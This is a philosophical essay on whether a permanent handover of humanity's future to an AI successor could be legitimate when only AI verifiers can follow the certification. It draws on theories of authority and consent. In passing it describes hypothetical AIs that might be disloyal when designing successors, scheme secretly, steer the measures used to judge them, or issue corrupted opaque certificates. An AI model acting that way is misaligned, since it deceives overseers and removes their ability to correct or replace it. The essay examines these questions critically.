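# Whether a handover certified only by AI could be legitimate without human understanding

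## What a handover certified only by AI would involve

An AI-certified handover is a hypothetical transfer to AI systems of the power to decide humanity's future, based on a verdict by other AI systems. At its most far-reaching, the receiving systems succeed humanity altogether. Writers on AI safety and political philosophy mostly discuss three relevant questions separately: whether people should let AI systems make the most important decisions, what makes power legitimate, and how much a person must understand for their agreement to count. They all bear on whether humanity could validly authorize a handover when AI systems vouch for the successor and no human can follow their reasons.

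### The test case

Suppose a panel of AI verifiers examines a new AI system and certifies that it is conscious and holds values that humanity would endorse on reflection. The verifiers publish their reasoning in full, but no person can follow it. Voters worldwide then choose whether to give the system permanent power to decide humanity's future. Seventy per cent vote yes, because of the certification.

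We also assume that the panel is right, which separates legitimacy from reliability, or how often the verifiers' verdicts are true. If the panel might be wrong, the vote could put a bad successor in charge, and that worry is serious enough to obscure any others. If the verdict is true, anything still wrong with the handover must lie in how people made the decision or in their right to make it. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) similarly supposes, for the sake of argument, that the people who exercise power through today's opaque AI systems use it for justified aims, and argues that there would still be cause for concern.

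The voters have only the certificate and whatever record the panel has built up. Unlike the reader, they have not been told to assume that the verdict is true.

The vote is imaginary, but people do propose handovers. The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI systems should come to make most high-stakes decisions because they could surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. One route would be to give digital minds political rights on the ground that their welfare matters morally, which helps explain why a certificate would cover consciousness as well as values. The post's conditions include strong evidence that the systems are not secretly scheming, a willingness to revise their values, stable preferences, and a record of good decisions in smaller matters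 such as running a company. People could check some of this themselves, such as by surveying professional philosophers on whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. The test case concerns what people could not check. Bentham's Bulldog also wants systems that sometimes hold moral views no human holds, and expects that people might not believe them.

A more technical plan also ends in a handover. According to the summary *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, people would by default hand over to AI systems just capable enough to automate AI research and the continuing technical work on safety. They would first ensure that these systems are aligned, meaning that the systems have the aims their makers intended.

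### Trust, decisions and succession

In March 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, posted a draft called *Types of Handoff to AIs* that distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when AI systems could do them grave harm and they rely on the systems choosing not to. They hand over decisions when AI systems decide on their own, or in effect decide because the person who signs off approves whatever they recommend.

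People already hand over both trust and decisions to AI on a small scale. A programmer who lets an AI system write most of his code hands over trust if the system could plant security holes that he would never notice. He hands over decisions when he stops choosing how to organise the code and accepts every suggestion that is not obviously insane. The draft takes its large-scale examples from the scenario *AI 2027*. The example for trust is set in September 2027, when Agent-4, a system that is superhuman at programming and helps to run its own network security, receives the task of designing and aligning its successor, Agent-5. If Agent-4 is disloyal, it and its descendants may well end up controlling the world. The example for decisions is set in July 2028, when a system called Safer-4 formally obeys a human Oversight Committee. Safer-4 negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart,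 and the committee doesn't object because every time it objected before, it ended up agreeing that it had been wrong.

The draft compares this second situation to a child king with a Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, but an outsider who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier's mind.

A system can be trustworthy and still be the wrong one to make decisions. The draft's example is a nonprofit board hiring a chief executive. A candidate might never lie to the board or resist dismissal, and the board might still turn him down because his values would take the organisation in a direction it does not want to go. The certificate in the test case therefore has to cover both the successor's good behaviour and what it would do if it were free to act as it chose.

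Some early readers found the distinction unclear. One pointed out that a company's employees could destroy the company if they all decided to, and that the working class could expropriate the shareholders, though nobody would naturally say the shareholders had handed over trust. The same reader doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that clearly felt like handing over trust. The AI Futures Project itself treats both handoffs as matters of degree. The criticism has force for a gradual drift, since there may be no moment when anyone could give or refuse permission. Bentham's Bulldog expects such moments even in a gradual transition, because at some point somebody would have to give AI systems control of the legal system. The test case includes one such moment, when the handover is put to a vote.

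Another reader asked whether there is also an "epistemic handoff", as when a president makes all his own decisions but bases them on briefings that an AI system wrote. The voters in the test case are in much the same position. They still make the decision, but their only grounds for it come from the panel. They have already trusted the verifiers before anyone counts a ballot, and they could not have told from the reasoning if the verifiers had been trying to install a bad successor.

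Full succession goes further than both handoffs. The child king keeps his crown and could dismiss the vizier if he grew up and found the courage. In a succession, the vizier takes the crown permanently, and in time there may be no king. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a current of "AI successionists" who are open to future digital species replacing humanity as we know it, and treats their position as a threat to humanity's ability to set its own goals. Some proposals would let an algorithm choose the successors' traits. The permanent transfer in the test case belongs in this category whether or not any human dies because of it, since people give up the power to decide what becomes of them and the power to take that decision back.

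### How many people can follow the reasoning

People often accept conclusions they cannot follow, and much depends on who else can follow them. In the mildest case, a whole profession can, even though most people cannot. Few patients can assess the evidence for a new medicine, but thousands of pharmacologists can, and they work for rival firms, regulators and universities and are free to contradict one another. In a harder case, only a few experts can follow, as with a long proof that a handful of mathematicians have worked through. Everyone else then depends on a small group that may share a blind spot or an interest. In the extreme case, which is the test case, nobody can follow, so even the best-informed people have to trust an AI.

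Lazar traces the opacity of AI systems to three sources: owners keep systems secret, the systems have too many parts for one person to grasp, and machine learning finds patterns too intricate for human analysts. Publishing a system removes the secrecy, and a team can divide up a system with many parts. Neither helps much with the intricate patterns, which Lazar says even leading researchers cannot understand. In the test case, the panel can publish everything, so these patterns are the only remaining obstacle to human understanding.

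Having a few experts who understand the certificate, rather than none, can matter even to ordinary voters, who would take somebody's word in either case. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) responds to a similar objection, that science has always relied on trust in other people's understanding. It argues that when no human understands a result, the community as a whole has a gap in its understanding, however capable the system that produced the result. It also argues that people who make scientific judgments have to answer to their community, and that current AI systems cannot. The first argument assumes that science exists to give humans understanding, and a voter who only wants the right successor need not share any such view. The second applies more easily to a handover, because voters could question human experts who had endorsed the certificate, set them against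 each other, and blame them afterwards.

A society can also lose its last few experts without choosing to. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) warns that a society without a community of people who think in mathematical terms will have fewer who can notice that a proof is incomplete, or that somebody has formalized the wrong question. The second failure matters for the certificate because "values humanity would endorse on reflection" is vague, and the verifiers must have turned it into something they could test. Even one person able to follow that step could ask whether the test preserved the phrase's meaning.

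### What is done with power, how, and by whom

Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. He holds that such power is suspect even when its holders are good, because it exposes people to the risk of wrongful interference, sets the powerful above everyone else, and stops a society from governing itself. A successor with permanent control over humanity's future would hold an extreme form of this power.

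He therefore asks three questions about anyone who holds power. The first is what they use it for, and the ends have to be good enough to justify it. The second is how they use it. They have to stay within limits, follow rules that people know in advance, treat like cases alike, and remain open to challenge and eventually to replacement. The third is who they are. They need authority, which is the right to exercise power and is different from the skill to exercise it well.

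Lazar assumes that authority to govern comes from democratic authorization, the act by which a group gives someone the right to exercise power over it. He compares this to a car owner's consent, which makes it permissible for a neighbour to drive the car away. A community's authorization similarly makes it permissible for officials to do things to its members that would otherwise wrong them. Unlike the owner's consent, authorization is collective, works through institutions, and gives people a reason to do what an official directs because the official directs it. Lazar adds a publicity requirement, that those who authorize power must be able to determine whether its holders use it legitimately and with proper authority.

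If the panel is accurate, that settles much of the "what" question in the successor's favour, but not all of it. Lazar thinks a good enough end can outweigh the objections to power only when no less objectionable means would achieve something comparable, and that a moral residue remains even then. A certificate about the successor's mind and values doesn't show whether a smaller or reversible arrangement would have served nearly as well. On the "how" question, the vote is a recognisable procedure, but nobody can replace the successor after the transfer. On the "who" question, the seventy per cent clearly voted, but that doesn't settle whether they had the right to give away what they did.

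Lazar uses "legitimacy" only for the "how" question. The handover calls for a wider sense that also covers the "who" question. In this sense, legitimacy is the moral standing of a decision made in the right way by those entitled to make it. Philosophers disagree about how closely legitimacy is tied to good results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010, revised 2023), Philip Pettit thinks that a state can impose a just order and still be illegitimate if it does so in the wrong way. John Rawls held that just institutions are always legitimate, though legitimate ones can be unjust. On Pettit's view, the test case could easily be a good outcome reached illegitimately. A follower of Rawls who found the handover illegitimate would have to conclude that the new order was not fully just either, whatever the successor's values.

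### Legitimacy and the belief in it

Acceptance by the seventy per cent would make a handover legitimate in one sense of the word. For the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when the people who live under it believe in its right to rule. Surveys and experiments measure this kind of legitimacy, often called perceived legitimacy. A ruler can have either perceived legitimacy or the right to rule without the other. The political theorist David Beetham took a position between the two, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports. He held that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which requires more than their believing that it is legitimate.

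The experiments show why approval is weak evidence of anything beyond itself. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 181 participants encountered policy decisions that went against their stated preferences. Participants rated the decisions as more legitimate if they had explored an interactive display that showed predicted support for a policy alongside other people's accounts of their own experience. The display may have given them good reasons to do so. But a slicker display might have had the same effect with worse reasons, and we couldn't distinguish the two cases from questionnaire ratings.

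Current public opinion does not suggest a seventy per cent majority. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a 2020 experiment in Germany by Starke and Lünich on decisions in public administration. Participants saw AI as more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them, and they consistently saw fully autonomous AI decisions as illegitimate. The experiment is six years old and concerned much smaller matters than the fate of humanity, but its result agrees with the sociological argument of *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) that a decision without a comprehensible justification looks arbitrary to people even when it is correct. If that is right, a real certificate of this kind would have trouble winning the vote. The test case assumes that the certificate is accurate and wins the vote, because the dispute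 is not about its accuracy or popularity.

Theories of legitimacy differ on whether it is a defect if people cannot understand an authority's reasoning. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) compares two of them. For Rawls, power must be justified by public reasons, and reasoning that citizens cannot understand compromises the public character of that justification. For Joseph Raz, an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do, so they need to assess its track record but need not understand its reasoning.

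Someone who has to judge the proposal can take the difficulties in the following order:

1. Does the panel's being right give it, or anyone who acts on its word, a right to decide?
2. If the right has to come from consent, how much must a person understand for her consent to count?
3. Who could give that consent for humanity, including those who voted no and those not yet born, and could they give it permanently?
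4. What must citizens be able to check for themselves, even if the reasoning is beyond them?
5. Where checking gives out, under what conditions may trust take its place?
6. What would a workable authorization look like in practice, and in what ways could it go wrong?

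## Whether being right gives a right to decide

The simplest argument for the handover is that the panel is right. If the successor is conscious and has good values, people might do better under it than governing themselves, and its power can seem to need no further justification.

### The case for letting the best judge decide

The general view behind this argument is instrumentalism, which says that a way of governing is legitimate because of its results. Arneson (2003), in *Defending the purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy*, applies it to democracy. He agrees, with qualifications, that a government today must be democratic to be legitimate. But he argues that when democracy is legitimate, it is because it has better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. On his view, democracy would no longer be legitimate if a feasible alternative had better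 consequences.

*An argument against a basic right to democratic say* reconstructs Arneson's view as resting on the principle that only good results can justify a right that gives someone significant power over other people's lives. Arneson thinks a basic right to a democratic say would give this kind of power, because elections decide what happens to everybody, not just the voter. The principle is plausible for many other kinds of power. For example, a surgeon can't justify operating on the grounds that it is her turn. In the test case, the principle would also require the voters who say no to justify their power by good results, because by keeping humanity's future in human hands they would exercise power over people not yet born and, if the certificate is true, over a conscious system.

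Bentham's Bulldog, whom Forethought's podcast notes identify as Matthew Adelstein, takes a similar view of democratic participation. Besides the preconditions mentioned earlier, he wants the AI systems to be far more intelligent than people before they make most decisions, with an intermediate period in which people make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI. These demanding conditions all concern the fitness of the AI systems, and none requires people's agreement, though he suggests ways it might come about. For instance, rival parties might each accept a handover because each expects the AIs to take its side.

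Bentham's Bulldog responds to the objection that the handover would disenfranchise humans, and that we should oppose even a benevolent dictator. He argues that almost all future minds may be digital, so continued human control could shut out far more beings than a handover would. People could also keep the solar system while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of the universe. He also finds it plausible that participation matters only for its results. His examples are that we don't let children vote, and that we wouldn't require input from people who know nothing about cancer before deciding which cancer treatments to develop.

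His reply about digital minds is the strongest, because it appeals to the same value as the objection. But it only supports giving digital minds a share in decisions. Even if they outnumbered and outvoted us, each human would still have a vote. In the test case, one system gets permanent power, and neither humans nor other digital minds have any say over it.

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that if disenfranchisement is a serious wrong, AI systems better than us at moral reasoning will know this and leave resources widely distributed. This is less convincing. A system that understood it had no right to rule would have a reason to refuse power. If it took power and governed lightly, people would keep their freedom only as long as the system allowed it.

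Finally, he argues that the number of beings who would benefit outweighs whatever is left of the objection. He cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans. He warns against taking the figure too literally, but concludes that a handover would in expectation benefit at least billions of beings for every human who lost a say. Someone who valued participation for its own sake might still accept losing it for a benefit that large.

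### What the arithmetic assumes

Suppose, using invented figures, that the panel judges proposals of this kind correctly 99 per cent of the time and the best human process does so 70 per cent of the time. If a correct decision is worth V and a mistaken one is worth nothing, relying on the panel is worth an average of 0.99V per decision and relying on people is worth 0.70V, a difference of 0.29V. If V is the value of a flourishing galaxy, a loss of democratic participation would have to be extraordinarily bad to outweigh that difference.

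The same figures count against a human veto. Bentham's Bulldog says that giving a rank amateur a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would not improve them. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers and the two sides make their mistakes independently. If people overruled the panel whenever they disagreed with it, they would replace a right answer with a wrong one in 297 cases out of a thousand (0.99 × 0.30) and correct an error in 7 (0.01 × 0.70).

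This argument seems decisive only because it treats all mistakes as equally harmful. People can vote again in ten years if they wrongly turn down a good successor, but not if they permanently install a bad one. Let A be the loss from a mistake by the panel and B the loss from a mistake by the humans. Relying on the panel has the lower expected loss only if 0.01A is less than 0.30B, so its mistakes must be less than thirty times as harmful as the humans' mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog replies that humans have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, so leaving power with them isn't necessarily the cautious choice. He would also like an early handover to be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. The test case has no such process. It stipulates that the panel is right this time, so the panel's 1 per cent error rate does no harm here, but the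 voters don't know that.

The calculation also compares only two options. Arneson's standard requires a system to do better than *any* feasible alternative, and the alternatives include people who take advice from AI systems, and partial or temporary handovers. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a 2012 critique by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, points out that which options are feasible may depend on who decides. A less accurate judge with better options can end up with a better result.

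The most doubtful assumption is that everyone means the same thing by "correct". Bentham's Bulldog gives an example that counts against his own argument. Totalists judge a population by its total welfare, so a vast number of barely happy lives could be ideal. Critical-level theorists think that an extra life improves things only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. He suggests that the best world for critical-level theorists might have about 1 per cent of the value that totalists think possible, and that critical-level theorists might consider the totalists' best world bad.

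Suppose we measure the panel's accuracy by totalist standards. Its correct verdicts lead to the totalist's ideal world, and its mistakes lead to the critical-level theorist's ideal. Suppose also that totalists score these worlds at 100 and 1, while critical-level theorists score them at −50 and 100. For totalists, the panel's expected score is about 99, compared with about 70 for the human process. For critical-level theorists, the panel's expected score is −48.5, compared with −5 for the humans, and it falls further as the panel becomes more accurate. Critical-level theorists can therefore agree that the panel is right 99 per cent of the time by totalist standards and still have good reason to prefer the less accurate humans.

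The certificate in the test case uses a standard that seems more neutral, the values humanity would endorse on reflection. But people might still disagree after reflecting. Bentham's Bulldog imagines that half would become totalists, 30 per cent would hold that we should benefit the people who exist rather than add happy ones, and 20 per cent would be critical-level theorists. If there are no moral facts, he would have AI systems act as a parliament with these proportions. Even if the panel got the proportions exactly right, a critical-level theorist could still ask why a parliament is the right way to combine these views. One reader commented on Forethought's newsletter that if true morality differs dramatically from human values, an AI aligned with human values might be unwilling to follow it, and an AI that did follow it might count as misaligned. The panel would have to choose a standard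 before it could be accurate, and the choice would favour some people over others.

Some instrumentalists try to judge political systems without assuming any particular conception of justice. Bennett (2017), in *Democracy and its relationship with the market*, defends such a view, which he calls impartial instrumentalism. It judges a system by its tendency to make good decisions, and in practice favours systems that make decision-makers more knowledgeable and better motivated. A panel could apply this test by certifying only that the successor is well informed and sincerely tries to do what is right. This would be more neutral than certifying that the successor's values are good, but voters would learn much less about what the successor would do.

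Even with an agreed scale of value, people would need a way to check the 99 per cent figure. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* describes a regress. To judge an AI ruler by its results, people need measures that capture what they care about, and the AI may be the only one able to tell whether the measures do so. People therefore could not responsibly use the instrumentalist argument to hand over power without independent evidence of accuracy. The regress does not refute instrumentalism, since a system might produce the best results even if no one could show it.

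### "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

Suppose that people do agree on a scale of value and the calculation favours the panel. It then shows which decision would be better. It doesn't show who is entitled to make the decision. Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, calls the step from knowing best to being in charge the expert/boss fallacy. He divides the case for "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best, into three claims:

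1. There are true standards for judging political decisions.
2. A relatively small number of people know these standards better than others do.
3. Their better knowledge justifies their having authority over the others.

Many opponents of epistocracy deny that there are political truths, or that some people know them better than others. Estlund thinks both claims are hard to deny, and accepts them at least for the sake of argument. He rejects the third claim, that knowing better gives someone the right to rule. This makes his reply useful for the test case, which stipulates that the experts exist and have reached the right answer.

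In Estlund's medical example, it makes sense to defer to a doctor about treatment, but her right to operate on us comes mainly from our consent, not her expertise. Few people have consented to their government in this way, and Estlund does not think that all political authority has to rest on consent. He proposes that a justification for political power must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. The view that one's own race has a right to rule the others is not qualified, so objections based on it carry no weight, but a mistaken view can still be qualified. The acceptability requirement develops Rawls's idea of public reason and applies mainly to coercion. Estlund uses "legitimacy" to mean the moral permission to issue and enforce commands because of the process that produced them. The successor would need this permission to impose its decisions on the thirty per cent.

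Estlund thinks accuracy matters. If all that mattered was a fair procedure, he says, we could replace elections with coin flips, which treat everyone equally because nobody can influence the outcome. We'd never accept that, which suggests that we expect voting to do better than chance. In the book's opening chapter, Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. A trial has moral force partly because it tends to convict the guilty and free the innocent. But within limits, its verdict binds people even when it is wrong. A jailer who correctly believes that a convicted prisoner is innocent still shouldn't open the cell, and a vigilante who correctly believes that an acquitted man is guilty still shouldn't punish him, because being right doesn't give either of them the authority to act.

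### When the expert is known to be right

Estlund applies his requirement even to experts who are right. His objection is therefore separate from one good reason to keep vigilantes from acting on their own judgment, which is that they often get things wrong. He supposes that the pope has a "pipeline to God's will", and argues that it still wouldn't follow that the state could coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. The atheists in this example are wrong, but they aren't crazy or vicious, and their point of view can still count.

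Many of the people who vote no in the test case are in the atheists' position. One of them might reject the certificate because she can't follow its reasoning, has never seen anyone test a comparable successor, and suspects that AI systems favour their own kind. We have stipulated that she is wrong, but that gives her no new evidence. Her doubts look reasonable enough to count as qualified, and if they do, the certificate cannot justify forcing her to live under the successor.

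The size of the majority makes no difference to this argument. Estlund's requirement concerns objections that someone could raise from a qualified point of view, whether or not anybody does, so even a unanimous vote would not guarantee that the justification met it. He also thinks unequal political power needs more justification than majority rule, because a majority rules a minority only on the decision at hand, while people who lack political power that others have are formally and permanently subject to them. In the test case, that subjection would be as permanent as possible.

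His objection has a limit. If everyone could see that the panel was right, perhaps because its predictions had come true for centuries in ways that nobody could reasonably dispute, the voter who doubted the certificate would no longer have grounds for doubt. Estlund allows that nondemocratic arrangements might in principle be acceptable to all qualified points of view. But the voter could still say, "I know it would govern us better, but the decision is ours." This objection would defeat the handover if it came from a qualified point of view, and Estlund deliberately leaves the list of disqualified views incomplete. The objection doesn't seem crazy or vicious, and many people would say the same about a neighbour who could manage their lives better than they do. But Estlund's requirement alone does not tell us whether to count it.

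Lazar answers the voter more directly. He grounds authority in democratic authorization, so even a universally recognised expert who used power well would have a strong claim to authority, but not authority itself, until the community licensed her to use that power.

Jason Brennan, a defender of epistocracy, argues that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote, according to the blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. His argument can avoid the expert/boss fallacy because it can challenge the voters' authority without first assuming that experts have a right to rule. But this does not obviously help the successor. If people who cannot assess the certificate are unfit to vote on it, that applies to the seventy per cent who voted yes as well as the thirty per cent who voted no. Nobody would then have authorized the successor, and its authority would have to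 rest on its accuracy alone.

### Authority as a service

An accurate panel has a stronger claim to authority under Joseph Raz's service conception. Its central claim, the normal justification thesis, is that a person normally has authority over others if they would comply better with the reasons they already have, such as reasons to keep their children safe, by following her directives than by trying to work out what to do themselves. A harbour pilot has this kind of authority over a captain who would otherwise run aground more often. The captain acts on the pilot's directions instead of weighing them against his own judgment, because he would lose the benefit if he reconsidered each one.

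In *Authority and Expertise* (2016), Viehoff draws on Raz to build what he considers the strongest argument that expertise creates a duty to obey. On this argument, someone is an expert for me on a subject if her judgments are more reliable than mine. I have reason to take permissible means of doing what morality requires of me, and following a more reliable judge is one of those means. So I have reason to follow the expert and set aside my competing judgment.

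This definition of expertise limits what the certificate could justify, because someone can be an expert for one person but not for another, and on one subject but not on another. The 99 and 70 per cent figures are averages, so people could still do better than the successor on many questions, perhaps including questions about their own families. The panel's expertise also differs from the successor's. Even if the panel is excellent at recognising good values, that shows nothing about how well the successor would run an economy. A service argument could support the successor's authority over flood defences or vaccine research if it proved more reliable there, but it gives much weaker support to permanent power over everything.

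Raz adds an independence condition, which restricts authority to matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker might choose better husbands than most women choose for themselves, but a woman may reasonably prefer to choose her own, even if she chooses worse. Humanity's future includes both kinds of question. Few people would insist on choosing a vaccine's composition themselves, but whether humanity should continue to govern itself seems more like the choice of a husband. Lazar imagines someone who bases every decision on horoscopes and happens to do very well. He thinks this person governs his own life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. Bentham's Bulldog would presumably answer that with galaxies at stake, getting the right answer matters more. To settle the disagreement, we would have to decide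 how much self-government is worth. The assumption of an agreed scale of value presupposes an answer to that question.

Viehoff says people must also be able to tell that an authority meets these conditions, because otherwise following it would not help them. If I find it as hard to identify the expert as to answer the original question, I am no better off. Suppose two panels give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. One is right 99 per cent of the time, so the other is right 1 per cent of the time. If I can pick the reliable panel 60 per cent of the time, I will be right about 60 per cent of the time by following my pick (0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01), which is worse than the human process at 70 per cent. To do better than the human process, I would have to pick the reliable panel just over 70 per cent of the time.

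The test case has only one panel, but voters face a similar problem. An accurate panel and a corrupted one could both publish reasoning that nobody can follow, so voters would have to tell them apart by their records. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* calls Raz's approach the most promising route to legitimate AI rule, but raises two difficulties with relying on records. A very capable system changes the world so much that people may be unable to estimate what would have happened without it. It may also be able to anticipate and influence the measures people use to judge it.

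Viehoff accepts that people can sometimes identify an expert reliably enough, but he doubts that they can do so in the politics of a diverse society, where different citizens have reason to follow different experts, so that no expert has general authority over everyone. His objection therefore survives the stipulation that the panel is right, because it depends on whether the people under an authority can recognise its expertise reliably enough to benefit from following it, whereas Estlund's depends on whether someone could object from a qualified point of view. On Viehoff's view, the seventy per cent might have a duty to follow the panel on some matters if they believed the certificate for good reasons, but not if they believed it because of good advertising, since they would then have been right only by luck.

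Viehoff also separates the claim that people must obey experts from the claim that experts should hold positions of authority. A community can sensibly look for an expert to fill an office whose powers rest on something other than expertise. But if it appoints the second-best candidate by mistake, that candidate has the authority, not the best one. The certificate might therefore help humanity fill an office it had validly created, even if the certificate could not create the office. We would still need to explain how humanity got the right to create an office with permanent and unlimited powers.

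### The comparison with medicine

People often follow medical advice they do not understand, and this seems to support the handover. Lazar discusses a 2019 argument by the ethicist Alex John London about accuracy and explainability in medical AI. Most people would choose a treatment that studies show works better, even if nobody knows why, over one that doctors can explain. When the stakes are high, the argument goes, accuracy matters much more than explanation. The stakes in a handover are higher than in any medical decision.

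Lazar first replies that this proves too much. The same argument would imply that it doesn't matter whether anyone uses power legitimately, so long as they use it wisely. He thinks we would have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator just because he is a dictator. Instrumentalists won't accept this, since they think a dictator who governed best would have the right to rule. Lazar adds that in any realistic scenario, illegitimate power is unlikely to be used wisely in the long run. That should worry instrumentalists, but it doesn't apply to the test case, which stipulates that the successor's values are good.

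His second reply better explains our reaction to the medical example. He identifies three features of medicine that make it reasonable to accept a mysterious treatment. Statistical studies and randomized trials can measure how well the treatment works. Where the health system works well, patients have good reasons to trust their doctors. And doctors' interests align with their patients' interests. He argues that many uses of AI to exercise power lack these features. For example, a judge might keep a defendant in jail because an algorithm predicts that he will be rearrested if released. Nobody can then check the prediction, because the defendant was never released.

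A handover has the same difficulty on a much larger scale. There is only one humanity, so researchers can't compare a handover with a control group, and after the transfer nobody would know what humans would have done with their future. Even if researchers could run a trial, they would need to agree on what to measure. Patients mostly agree that survival and relief from pain are good, whereas totalists and critical-level theorists disagree about which future counts as a success. A drug trial can also count deaths, but no comparable outcome would confirm that the successor was conscious. Even if the certificate is true and the successor's interests match ours, voters would have to rely on the panel's word and its record on other questions, without the trial evidence that the patient in London's example has.

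The two cases also differ in who bears the consequences. A patient who chooses the mysterious treatment chooses only for herself, and can usually stop taking it. Her choice shows that an adult can reasonably prefer accuracy to understanding when deciding about her own body, but not that her doctor could give it to her without asking, or that seventy per cent of the ward could choose it for everyone.

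### Emergencies

Even if these objections hold, people may sometimes be right to act on an expert's word without proper authority. Suppose a second, hostile AI system will seize permanent control within a week. The certified successor can stop it, but only if people give it power over every major computer network and military force immediately. There is no time for a vote. A small group of officials believes the panel and hands over the power, and the panel turns out to be right.

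It is hard to say that the officials should have let the hostile system win. On Lazar's view, they would be justified, all things considered, in making the transfer, because the end is good enough to outweigh the objections and they had no better means. But Lazar distinguishes outweighing an objection from silencing it. If the officials had obtained authority legitimately, that would have silenced the objection that they had no right to hand over everyone's future. In the emergency, the good end only outweighs it. Arneson's principle does not allow this distinction. If the transfer did have the best results, an instrumentalist would say that it was legitimate and that nobody has a remaining complaint about who made it.

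The philosopher Joel Feinberg's example of a hiker in a blizzard supports Lazar. The hiker breaks into a locked cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. Most people think that he acts permissibly but still owes the owner compensation. Needing the cabin doesn't make it his, and he has to leave once the storm has passed. The officials would similarly owe people an explanation and have to return the power as soon as the danger was over.

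Some states have tried to write these limits into law. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* gives the example of the Roman dictatorship, in which the Senate could grant one man full authority for up to six months to preserve the constitution, but not to change it. Cincinnatus received this power in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days, and resigned at once. The arrangement worked while the dictator was only somewhat more powerful than the people around him and could expect to suffer if he refused to step down. A far more capable successor might return the power only if it wanted to, because nobody could force it.

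In most emergencies, then, the argument from necessity supports a temporary handover at most. The hostile system is a reason to give the certified successor control only until that system is defeated. If a worse emergency arose in which only a permanent transfer would prevent a catastrophe, Lazar's view could permit that too. But people would never get back the power to approve or undo the transfer, and those who had never agreed to it would still have a complaint, even if the successor governed them well.

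## What a person must understand to give valid consent

People who agreed to a handover might have no complaint about who made it, just as a patient who agrees to an operation has no complaint against the surgeon for performing it. But the patient's agreement counts only if she knows something about the operation, and the voters in the test case do not know why the certificate is true.

### How consent works and how ignorance defeats it

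Consent makes it permissible to do something to a person that would otherwise wrong her. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich 2018), saying yes or signing a form is valid consent to an act if and only if the person thereby waives her right against that act. The waiver usually covers only one act and one person. A patient who lets her doctor draw blood has not agreed to let anyone else put a needle in her arm, or to let the doctor hug her.

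According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, people consent to an act "under a certain description". Someone who gets the description wrong may therefore not have consented at all. In one of Millum and Bromwich's examples, a doctor asks to draw a patient's blood, and he says yes because he thinks she is an amateur artist who wants to sketch it, so he has not given her permission to use a needle.

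The doctor may be blameless if she had no reason to suspect the mistake, but whether the consent was valid still affects what happens afterwards. Suppose a neighbour asks if he can have your lawn blower, and you say yes because you heard "lawn mower". He does nothing wrong by taking the blower, but Millum and Bromwich point out that you have cause to ask for it back, which you would not have if your consent had been valid. After a permanent handover, people could not take anything back, even if everyone had acted in good faith.

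Predicting that someone would consent is also different from getting their consent. If a friend correctly predicts that you will lend him your car and takes it before you answer, you can object that you hadn't agreed. The certificate is a similar prediction about the values humanity would endorse on reflection. Even if that prediction were perfect, people would not yet have consented.

### Three accounts of what people must understand

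Faden and Beauchamp (1986) give the most demanding of the three accounts in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*. They think informed consent, in its basic sense, is an autonomous authorization. Their chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* gives four conditions: a person must authorize a professional to do something, do so intentionally, have substantial understanding, and be substantially free of other people's control.

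A person who authorizes an act uses her own right to give someone else the right to act, and she takes on some responsibility for the result. Submitting to an act doesn't authorize it. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal has not given permission for it, and Faden and Beauchamp think that patients often submit to doctors in the same way. To authorize an act, a person must understand that she is giving this right and taking on this responsibility, and understand what she is authorizing. As Millum and Bromwich read them, Faden and Beauchamp require her to understand the facts that would incline her one way or the other.

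Faden and Beauchamp distinguish this kind of consent from consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules. In their example, 19-year-old Carol donates a kidney to her twin sister after careful thought, in a state where people cannot legally consent to surgery until they are 21. She has autonomously authorized the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. Conversely, a patient who signs a valid form without reading it can give legally effective consent without autonomously authorizing the treatment. Similarly, the vote in the test case might satisfy every rule of election law even if few voters had autonomously authorized anything.

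*How to rethink informed consent*, a chapter of Manson and O'Neill's 2007 book, starts from communication instead of autonomy. They criticise the usual picture of information as something that flows from one person to another, because it hides what people do when they communicate. They see consent as a way of setting aside particular rights, obligations and prohibitions. It can never be fully specific, and they argue that more specific consent isn't always better. The parties must communicate well enough for one to give the other a definite permission, which requires them to be intelligible and honest. If the panel publishes a proof that nobody can read, it has not communicated its reasons to voters. But voters could still give a definite permission without those reasons, provided they knew which rights they were setting aside.

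Millum and Bromwich's account requires the least understanding. They think a person needs to understand only that she is being asked for consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she would be consenting to. She doesn't have to understand the risks or the purpose of the act, though the person asking usually has to disclose them. For example, I can validly consent to your borrowing my car for an hour without knowing why you need it.

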